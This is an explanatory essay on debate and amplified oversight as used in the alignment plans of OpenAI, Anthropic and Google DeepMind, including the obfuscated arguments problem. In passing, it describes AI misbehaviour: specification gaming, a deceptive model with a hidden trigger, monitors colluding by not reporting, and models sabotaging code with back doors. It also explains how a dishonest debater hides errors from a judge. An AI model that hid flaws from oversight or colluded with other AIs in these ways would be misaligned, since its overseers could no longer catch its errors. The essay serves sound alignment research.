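# Debate and amplified oversight in the alignment plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

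## What debate is for, and the jobs a safety plan can give it

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers, and a judge, human or AI, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. It is one of a group of methods, called scalable oversight, that aim to keep supervision reliable when the system is more capable than its supervisor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published accounts of how they hope to align such systems, that is, to get them to behave as people intend. All three include debate or a closely related method, but they rely on it to very different degrees.

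Companies already train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. In the hardest tasks, people cannot judge even the finished output, because its flaws are too subtle to spot.

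Suppose a firm asks an AI system to rewrite its payments software, which is several hundred thousand lines long. The new version passes the firm's tests, but if two refund requests for the same order arrive at the same instant, it pays both. A reviewer with an afternoon to check the code will probably miss this and approve the work.

That mark is an oversight signal, meaning a judgement of an AI output, such as a score or a preference, that developers use to train or check the system. Here the signal is wrong, and training on it rewards code that looks right to a hurried reviewer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call tasks "beyond human scale" when one person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the material to judge them. In such cases developers tend to fall back on a proxy they can measure, and a strong enough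 learner will find where the proxy differs from the real goal. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduce an example from Atari games. When an agent was trained against a frozen reward model, its predicted score kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

### Four ways to help the judge

Critique, debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all use AI systems to make the judging easier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) groups such methods under the term "amplified oversight". The goal is to get the feedback a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit.

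Critique is the simplest job. A second model reads the payments code and writes that the refund function checks the balance before it locks the record, so two requests can both pass. The reviewer now has only a dozen lines to read. Shah and colleagues cite two experiments with model-written critiques. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to write critiques, which helped people find problems in summaries. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues did the same for model-written code, and reviewers with the critic caught more bugs than those without it. But critics also invent problems (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*), so the reviewer still has to decide whether the critique is right.

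Debate adds a reply to the critique, and a reply to the reply. Suppose the judge asks whether a codebase lets a customer get back more than they paid. One debater answers yes and the other no, and they take turns making short statements. The first shows the refund function. The second replies that the database rejects duplicate refunds. The first then shows the lines that define the refunds table, which contain no such rule. The judge could never have read the whole codebase, but can compare these few excerpts and name a winner. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each debater for exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues say that debate fails if the excerpts can be faked. It must also be harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they call their central claim and regard as an empirical question in any given setting. Debate is mainly used during training, and afterwards the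 model can answer questions without it.

In iterated amplification, the human reviewer H works with several copies of the current model X, a team that Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X). The reviewer splits the refund question into smaller ones (which functions issue refunds? does each lock the record first? does anything else enforce the limit?), the copies answer, and the reviewer combines their answers. X is then trained to give the team's final answer by itself. As X improves, so does the team, which then produces better training data for X. Nobody has to see the entire codebase, because each subquestion can concern a smaller piece of it. The main conceptual difference from debate is that an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, rather than a debater with a position to defend. The original experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance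 between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, focuses on training the helpers. Developers first use human feedback to train a helper on a task people can judge, such as describing what a single function does or writing a test for it. People then use that helper to evaluate a system that writes whole modules, and use helpers trained at that level to evaluate a system that rewrites the payments software. The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. It also requires the evaluation to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks how the code handles simultaneous requests, training at best leaves that behaviour to chance. Leike and colleagues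 suggest having one agent propose the list of things to check and another criticise it for omissions, which makes the method quite similar to debate. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes grow into larger ones at the next level.

It is still unsettled how much debate improves the signal in practice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people, using debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. By design, roughly half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Individual judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while hearing a single AI advocate produced no improvement. The gain from debate is real, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected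 from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The experiments of Elasky and colleagues are closer to the payments example, though they used competitive-programming problems and logic puzzles, which are far smaller than a codebase. Debate made weaker AI judges better at labelling a stronger model's answers in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which is the more harmful mistake in training because it teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked what the critic said.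 A single critique with no rebuttals gave most of the benefit, so at least for labelling answers on these tasks, the back-and-forth that distinguishes debate from critique has not yet been shown to be worth the extra computation.

### What a correct signal leaves open

Even if debate worked perfectly and every codebase the model wrote in training received the right score, the model could still write dangerous code for a customer after training.

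Shah and colleagues separate two sources of misalignment. In specification gaming, the training signal is flawed and the model exploits the flaw. In goal misgeneralisation, the model pursues an unwanted goal in situations unlike those it trained on. Amplified oversight addresses specification gaming, but goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the signal is correct. For example, if all the training projects shared one security checklist, a model that had learned to keep software secure and a model that had learned to satisfy the checklist would write the same code and correctly receive the same reward. The two models would behave differently only when given software that the checklist does not fit, such as the control software for a medical device.

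Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, draws a similar line between outer alignment (would we like a model that pursued the training objective?) and inner alignment (does training produce a model that pursues it?). Leike and colleagues add a more mundane failure, the reward-result gap, in which the reward is right but training stalls or explores too little to reach the behaviour it favours. From the start, Irving and colleagues expected to need other methods alongside debate even if debate worked, and said that they had not designed it to solve robustness problems.

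More varied training data should help, but it probably won't be enough. Shah and colleagues describe a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. Anyone can verify the factors by multiplying them, but developers can't include them in a training example if they can't find them.

A plan therefore needs other parts besides a training signal. One is validation, which means checking the model once it exists. Developers can run evaluations, have a team try to break the model, or use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Shah and colleagues advise using different techniques for validation than for training. If bad behaviour disappears while a model trains against a judge, either the model has improved or it has learned to misbehave in ways the judge cannot detect, and using the same judge for validation would not show which.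 For this reason, Hubinger pairs debate with transparency tools. He cites the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares such checks to a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf, because developers who find something wrong can discard the model and start over. Hubinger doubts, however, that checks made only after training would catch a model that was actively trying to trick them.

The rest is containment, which tries to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. At the payments firm, the model would have no permission to change the live system, a monitor would read each proposed change, and an engineer would audit the suspicious ones. Debate can be used here too. Shah and colleagues describe tiered monitoring, in which a monitor that needs few resources passes doubtful cases to monitors that need more, including amplified oversight. So a plan that mentions debate may use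 it to train the model, to monitor it, or both.

### Three jobs and a test

A plan can make debate its *central guarantee*, so that the whole argument for safety depends on debate giving correct results. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case of roughly this kind in 2025, which Elasky and colleagues summarise. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this one, debate supplies the trusted reward signal, but that is not sufficient, and the argument also needs assumptions about whether training converges, whether the model explores enough, and whether debaters can hide errors in long arguments.

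Debate can also be a plan's *main research focus*, which means that most of the company's oversight research goes into it. A company may choose this focus because debate looks like the most promising approach, without claiming that it works yet. Or debate can be one *layer* among several safeguards, with the others expected to prevent harm if it fails. A company can make debate its main research focus and still treat it as one layer in its safety argument, so the number of pages or researchers it devotes to debate doesn't show how much the argument depends on it.

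A better test is to imagine that debate fails because the judge picks the wrong winner on the refund question and nobody notices. We can then ask which of the plan's claims would no longer hold and what would catch the error.

If debate is the central guarantee and it fails, the company can no longer claim that the system is safe, and the safety argument includes nothing else to catch the mistake. If debate is only the main research focus, the forecast that a reliable signal would be ready in time was wrong, and the company now needs another method. Whether anything catches the faulty code then depends on the rest of the plan. If debate is one layer, the plan loses its assurance that the training signal was sound, but a stress test or a monitor may still find the double refund.

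That possibility depends on the other layers failing in different ways, because extra safeguards add little protection if they all share the same weakness. If the monitor is a second debate before the same judge, an argument that fooled the judge once will probably do so again. Shah and colleagues also worry about collusion, where a misaligned AI monitor deliberately does not report what it detects.

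It also matters whether debate, when it fails, leaves the judge unsure or convinced of a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues wrote, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a report on debates between people, asked judges for probabilities instead of verdicts, reasoning that debate stays useful even where it can't verify an answer, as long as judges are well calibrated or at least avoid being confidently wrong. That is good enough if debate is one layer of a safety plan, since a firm whose judge reports fifty-fifty on refunds can give an engineer a week with the module. But if debate is the plan's central guarantee, every question it leaves unsettled is a place where the safety argument is unsupported.

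The test has to fit what each document claims to be. The three companies and their staff have published company plans, research roadmaps, lists of suggestions and personal posts. Leike and colleagues warn readers not to mistake their research direction for a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out, and Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda with many open problems. A list of topics that staff would like to see studied does not claim that any system is safe, so the failure of one topic refutes very little.

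Three questions apply to every plan. What does it use debate for? What else does it use alongside debate in training, validation and containment? And what happens when an argument contains an unlocatable flaw, an error that neither the debaters nor the judge can point to, even if they suspect it exists?

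## The original case for debate and the flaw neither debater can locate, 2018–2020

Any hope of making debate a central guarantee starts from a theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper. It shows that, under idealised conditions, a judge who can check only short arguments can still settle questions whose full justification is too long for anyone to read. In OpenAI's experiments with human debaters two years later, some arguments contained flaws that neither debater could locate. The theorem doesn't protect against such arguments.

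### One path through a very large tree

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are below one million. The answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,500. The judge has no time to test a million numbers, so Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, Bob again picks a wrong one, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. To name the winner, the judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up and test whether that last number is prime.

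Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how short a debate can be. Counting the primes of up to 100 digits one by one would mean testing 10<sup>100</sup> numbers, but a debate about the total needs only about 330 rounds. The possible challenges and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. The judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from that path because Bob helped to choose it. If Alice's total were false, Bob could have led the judge to a false figure, so if he doesn't, that is evidence for her total. Similarly, a beginner watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate their moves, but can count the score at the end and see who won.

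The theorem makes this precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If an agent supplies evidence for H to check, H can settle the questions in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. A second agent who can reply to the evidence extends the range further, and so does each additional reply. With n statements, Alice can win on question q if

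∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H finds in her favour. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such debates can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof takes a few lines, because a textbook result already shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form of the formula above.

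The theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, so each finds a winning statement whenever one exists. It also assumes a judge that has limited time but never makes a mistake about what it can check. Irving and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and call the result an analogy, since they don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The assumption about the debaters matters a great deal even in the prime-counting debate, because Bob can't tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted without the correct count for that half. This count is easy to compute below one million, but for 100-digit numbers the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite would take something like 10<sup>50</sup> steps.

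### Debates between people

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate on people in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful reasoning but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

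The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. It wanted a procedure that put dishonest answers at a fundamental disadvantage, rather than one that gave honesty only a slight statistical edge. The first judges of its free-form debates were online workers, who tended to rush. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

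Part of the trouble was that dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. So the team divided the debate into rounds. In each round, the debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's, and the next round deals with one of the disputed claims. The judge decides the whole debate based on the final round, when the dispute should be narrow enough to settle.

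Dishonest debaters found ways around this too, as Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* in December 2020. They could make claims that were each true but together misleading, which left the honest debater with nothing false to challenge. The researchers responded by letting debaters also dispute which answer the claims supported. A dishonest debater could also keep returning to the same question to stop the debate from reaching anything the judge could settle, so the researchers began deducting a few points for choosing the next topic. Overconfidence also helped debaters win. If the right probability for a claim was 98%, a debater who said 99.99% would look better 98% of the time. The new rules scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins.

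### Cross-examination

Ambiguity needed a more elaborate fix. In a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, whose displacement does increase without making the water spill, or the ice and air together, whose displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater switched between these meanings to defend whichever claim was under attack, and the honest debater had trouble explaining the switch within 250 characters.

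Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate moved on to, so it can't pick whichever meaning helps its case. If copies give the same answer each time, their answer settles what "the iceberg" means, and the honest debater attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can't save a copy of a person, so the researchers devised substitutes for human debates, such as returning to the disputed statement and replaying the debate from there.

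An experiment in the 2018 paper suggests that debate helps a judge more when the liar has to commit to one false answer. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a handwritten image showed, while a judge program saw only the six pixels they revealed. When the judge saw six random pixels instead, it was right 59.4% of the time. After a debate in which the liar had to name a false digit in advance, it was right 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could steer the judge towards different wrong digits depending on how the debate went.

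In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of questions whose "yes" answers can have exponentially long proofs. Debaters may need to refer to intermediate results that are too big to describe fully to the judge, and a vague description lets a dishonest debater change the details later. Cross-examination makes that debater commit to all the details at the start, even though the judge never sees most of them.

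But a liar who has committed to every detail is still safe if nobody can tell which detail is false.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends the false claim that the payments software from the previous section never pays a refund twice. She splits it into ten claims, one about each module. She splits each of these into ten claims about functions, and each of those into ten small steps that an engineer could check. Her argument now rests on 1,000 steps. All of them must be true for the argument to hold, but one is false.

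If Bob knows which step is false, debate works well. He challenges the module that contains it, then the function, then the step itself. The judge reads 30 claims, checks one and finds the error.

Now suppose that neither debater knows where the error is. Bob must guess the module, then the function, then the step, with a one in ten chance of being right each time. He therefore has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the error, and otherwise Alice wins. Shah and colleagues likewise say that an opponent in this position can do no better than guess at random.

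Cross-examination doesn't help Bob, because every copy of Alice gives the same 1,000 steps with the same meanings, and none of them knows which step is false. Repeating the debate doesn't help much either. The judge would have to check 500 different steps to have an even chance of finding the error, which removes most of the advantage over reading the whole argument. Adding levels lowers Bob's chance further, because the number of steps grows much faster than the number of claims the judge reads. With six levels instead of three, the judge would read 60 claims instead of 30, but Bob's chance of finding the error would fall to one in a million.

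Barnes and Christiano show how to build an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can locate, for any false claim F. They use a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. Alice asserts that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. If A is true, her second assertion is false, because F is false. If A is false, her first assertion is false and her second counts as true by the rules of formal logic. So exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can't tell which without settling A. Alice can then split each assertion in the same way, using new statements that neither debater can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

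Bob can know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from cryptography in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. For some large numbers, no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time, and much of the world's encrypted data is safe because of this. Alice can therefore claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that no range contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that one of the ranges does, but he has no known practical way to find out which.

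In one of the physics debates, Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was fairly sure that they squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. On the honest side, she was confident that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Barnes and colleagues point out that the judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But the judge would then be weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

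### Why "there is an error somewhere" does not help

Bob can truthfully tell the judge that the payments argument contains an error he can't locate, but a liar can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose another firm's software really never pays a refund twice, and an honest debater defends that claim with 1,000 true steps. A dishonest opponent can still say that at least one step must be false, without identifying it.

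The judge now faces two debates that look almost identical. In each, one side presents a long argument and the other insists that it contains an error. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that an argument is sound, then checks 100 of its steps at random and finds no errors. The sound argument would always pass this check, but the flawed one would also pass nine times out of ten, so the judge should end up only about 53% confident.

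If the judge accepts any argument in which no one has found a flaw, the judge will accept the false claim 999 times out of 1,000. If a complaint is enough to defeat an argument, a liar can defeat any sound argument of this length by complaining about it. The judge could also refuse to decide, but that gives the dishonest debater a draw and provides no useful training signal.

In the cryptographic case, the obfuscated argument looks suspicious. The honest debater can explain that finding factors is known to be hard, so Bob's failure to find one means little, whereas someone would probably have found an error in the proof behind the fast test. Barnes and Christiano therefore didn't expect that example to cause real trouble. They were worried because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and these looked much like honest ones. The honest arguments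 were also long, and one mistake could invalidate them. Two that they mapped out had already reached around 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

This evidence consists only of worked examples built by people looking for ways to break debate, and the discussion under the post shows that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the experiments to suggest that training might naturally lead debaters to obfuscate in some settings. That is plausible, since the tactic wins, but the experiments involved people and did not train any models.

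### Errors the judge cannot follow, and reasons nobody can state

A debate can also fail when a debater knows where the error is but can't get the judge to see it. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge checking a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, but the judge has no idea what the lemma means. Smaller steps, more explanation or a better judge may solve this problem. Someone who doesn't know the technical terms can sometimes still see that a conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. With an obfuscated argument, by contrast, even the best engineer in the world would not know which of the 1,000 steps to check first.

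A debater may also be right for reasons it can't put into words. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what a model works out step by step from what it picks up by finding patterns in data. A model trained on millions of programs might recognise the kind of code that tends to pay twice, without having any chain of reasoning it could present. Debate is designed to check reasoning, so it helps little here even if nobody makes a false argument. Barnes and Christiano think human experts are often in the same position. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

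The two problems make each other worse. If Bob distrusts the payments software only because of his experience with similar code, he has no argument of his own to offer against Alice's 1,000 steps.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The argument for a guarantee starts from the premise that if a claim is false, at least one of the parts supporting it is false. The opponent challenges a false part, then a false part of that one, and continues until they reach a false step that the judge can check. The judge rejects that step and the debater who lied loses, so a system trained to win learns to tell the truth.

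Obfuscated arguments break that reasoning's assumption that the opponent will challenge a false part. A false part still exists at every level, and the judge would still reject the false step on seeing it, but the opponent can't find it. The theorem still holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know which part to challenge, but real debaters wouldn't. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize the problem, a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation but that an honest one can beat only by solving an intractable problem. This is the opposite of the 2018 paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Making both debaters smarter may not restore the balance, since a smarter liar can hide the error behind harder questions.

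The loss is large. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters can compute only in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the claims with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and the judge to check, possibly using random sampling. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows the same loss in a debate with only two levels. If a model answers every subquestion by a shortcut that neither side can verify, and exactly one answer is wrong, the opponent has to check every answer to find it, so following a single path saves no work.

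Random challenges can still expose errors in some long arguments. If the payments claim would fail only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, 22 random challenges would expose an error about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore call obfuscation a quantitative limitation. They think debate may still let people check arguments too long to follow unaided, if those arguments are small enough to search or would still hold despite a few errors. They also believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. They had no fix in 2020, and later protocols, including the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, are attempts at one.

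## OpenAI, 2022–2024: AI help with evaluation as the route to an automated alignment researcher

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI systems became, and that finding one was probably very hard. OpenAI therefore planned to build an AI system that does alignment research faster and better than people do, and to hand the harder problem over to it. The plan contained no fix for obfuscated arguments. Instead, it required debate and related methods to work only well enough to supervise that system's research.

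### Three pillars, with debate in a list

The first pillar of the plan was RLHF, which OpenAI already used for its products. The main example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. People preferred its answers to those of an untuned model 100 times larger. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Leike, Schulman and Wu still didn't expect RLHF to be enough once models did work that people couldn't judge.

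The second pillar was to train AI systems that help people evaluate, and the third was to train AI systems that do alignment research. The third depended on the second because people would spend more and more of their time reviewing research done by AI systems. Leike, Schulman and Wu believed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help.

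Debate comes up once, under the second pillar, in a list with recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification, and OpenAI then says that its "main direction" is based on recursive reward modelling. The examples that follow are all forms of assistance: a model that summarises the chapters of a book so that a person can judge a summary of the whole, a model that looks up quotes and links for checking facts, a model that criticises its own summaries, and a planned set of coding tasks that people find hard to judge unaided. None of them has two systems argue before a judge. Assistance of this kind is still fairly close to debate, because when one agent criticises another's plan and the verdict is simply pass or fail, one wins exactly when the other loses, as Leike once pointed out in a forum comment.

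So the main research focus was AI-assisted evaluation, with debate as one possible form of it. The plan included little else. In the first item of its list of limitations, OpenAI acknowledged that the plan "underemphasizes the importance of robustness and interpretability research" and that the company was underinvesting in both. It also warned that AI assistance could amplify small biases in the assistant, that lessons from current models might not carry over if progress came in jumps, that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, and that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

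If the assisted reviewer approved flawed work, almost nothing in the 2022 plan would catch it. One reader complained about this in the comments on Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), which relayed the view of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that OpenAI deserved credit for publishing a plan, even one they disagreed with. The reader compared the plan to a theorem that assumes X, with a proof that never uses X. OpenAI called interpretability important, but the plan would have been the same without it.

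### Fifty percent more flaws

OpenAI's strongest evidence for the second pillar came from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained GPT-3-style language models on examples of people answering questions about short texts and criticising the answers. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who never gives orders and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". When asked about the setting, the model answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game setting.

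The researchers then asked people to find flaws in answers, with or without critiques written by the model. Some answers came from a model, some from people trying to answer well, and some from people asked to write something plausible but wrong. People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In the deliberately misleading answers, they also found the planted flaw 50% more often.

That was a striking result for 2022, but it is a relative figure. A reader who finds four of twenty flaws alone and six with help has improved by 50% and still missed fourteen. The texts were also short, mostly under 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so a careful reader could have checked the answers without help. Leike made a similar point in a personal post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He found the size of the effect surprising because the model was not superhuman and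 the task was not hard for people, and he wondered whether the human labellers simply hadn't been very careful. The help did less when OpenAI tried a harder task. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Leike described preliminary experiments in which people who could not code used an AI assistant to look for problems in code. He said they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions".

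Saunders and colleagues also tried to measure whether their models had knowledge of flaws that they left out of their critiques. They asked a model whether an answer contained a flaw and what the flaw in that same answer was. If the model often detected flaws correctly but couldn't or didn't name them, there was a gap between its discrimination and its critiques. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers found no clear trend of critiques catching up with discrimination, and concluded that large models still have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. Leike was more optimistic about the same measurements. He called the gap surprisingly small and said that his team had since struggled to produce a clear example of it, but he found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink as models grew.

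### Training, validation and stress tests in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, within four years. The team would have 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured up to then. Its first step was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, because output would grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold only if that much of the work was automated.

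The announcement divides the work into three parts. The first uses scalable oversight to provide a training signal on tasks that people find hard to judge, and includes research on how models generalise to tasks nobody supervised. The second is validation, which means searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal computations. The third is a stress test, which involves deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the other techniques detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

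The word "debate" does not appear in the announcement, even in the footnotes, but the announcement names no other oversight method either. When Filan asked Leike for typical examples, debate was the first he gave, followed by recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification. The omission therefore does not indicate a change of mind. Debate had become one of several methods that could serve the same role in the plan.

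The important change from 2022 is that the plan no longer relies on the training signal alone. Leike told Filan that developers should not train the model on the validation tests, as Shah and colleagues later advised too. He considered interpretability one such test, though neither necessary nor sufficient for success. OpenAI also said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it had been solved.

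Filan pressed Leike on how the loop could go wrong if people reward critiques that sound good instead of critiques that are right. The helper would learn to write convincing but wrong critiques, people would use it to judge the next helper, and both would get better at finding things that only seem like problems. Leike agreed that this was one of the key things to figure out about scalable oversight. He proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it takes to get that model past the oversight.

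### Leike and Christiano on obfuscated arguments

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked under the announcement there whether interest in debate and amplification had faded because of the obfuscated arguments problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange, with names, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023).

Leike replied that OpenAI still planned to pursue these methods, and that he expected scalable oversight to do "a lot of the heavy lifting" in aligning a human-level research model, though not all of it. He didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He said there had never been good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely, and he didn't think the problem would be a big obstacle "for a while" on some of the tasks OpenAI cared about most,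 including alignment research. He explained the silence by saying that few people wanted to run more experiments on toy tasks or with humans only, and that language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, answered separately. He thought debate or amplification was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was working on, and he called obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle. But he had seen little indication that these arguments were a practical problem for aligning systems modestly smarter than people.

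Neither Christiano nor Leike defends debate as a central guarantee for arbitrarily capable systems, and both think it could be useful for the first automated researchers. They differ mostly in what they were working on. It is less clear how reassuring the lack of practical trouble should be. Christiano remarked that research on debate had mostly dealt with more boring practical issues, and Leike said the models of the time couldn't do much more than write critiques. Long, obfuscated arguments were unlikely to turn up in such experiments, whether or not they would be a problem later. Leike had written in his 2022 post that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. By that standard, the lack of trouble was a fair reason to keep researching these methods, but not yet to trust them with an important system.

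### Flaws that none of the systems knows about

Later in the thread, Leike said he wanted AI systems that help evaluate other systems' outputs and tell people "all of the problems they know about". He thought the key question was whether a smart system could sneak malicious code past a motivated human supervisor who has an equally smart system to help.

This is a good aim for dealing with sabotage. If a model plants a back door in the payments software, it knows where the back door is, and Leike argued to Filan that a second copy of the model should presumably recognise it too. Developers can train the copy to tell good code from sabotaged code, and because that training can adjust every part of the network, it ought to bring out whatever the copy knows. If the copy also names nearly every flaw it can detect, hiding one from it should be difficult.

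An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that nobody planted or can find. The aim helps much less with such arguments, and the gap between discrimination and critiques can mislead. Suppose developers test a model on 100 flawed programs. It correctly marks 80 as flawed, and when asked for critiques, it names the flaw in 75 of those. The gap is only five programs, which looks reassuring. But the gap leaves out the 20 programs that the model failed to mark as flawed, so a model that could not detect some type of flaw at all would have a gap of zero on that type.

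The model may also detect signs of a flaw it can't locate. That case does count toward the gap, but getting the model to report everything it detects won't close the gap, because all it can report is that there is a mistake somewhere.

Leike addressed the obfuscated arguments problem in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He responded to the example of the large number whose factors nobody can find by saying that a helper could explain the fast primality test to a person, who could accept it as sufficient evidence. That is true, but Barnes and Christiano had no such test for the physics arguments that had worried them.

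He then considered a harder case, in which a model relies on an intuition it can't justify, for instance by writing code that only works if a certain number is prime. The helper points out that there is no evidence that the number is prime, and people reject the code, whether the model was right or was trying to insert a bug. Leike accepted that people would sometimes have to use worse code or do the work themselves. He thought this was acceptable for an automated researcher, which doesn't have to compete in a market and only has to be useful to the people who run it.

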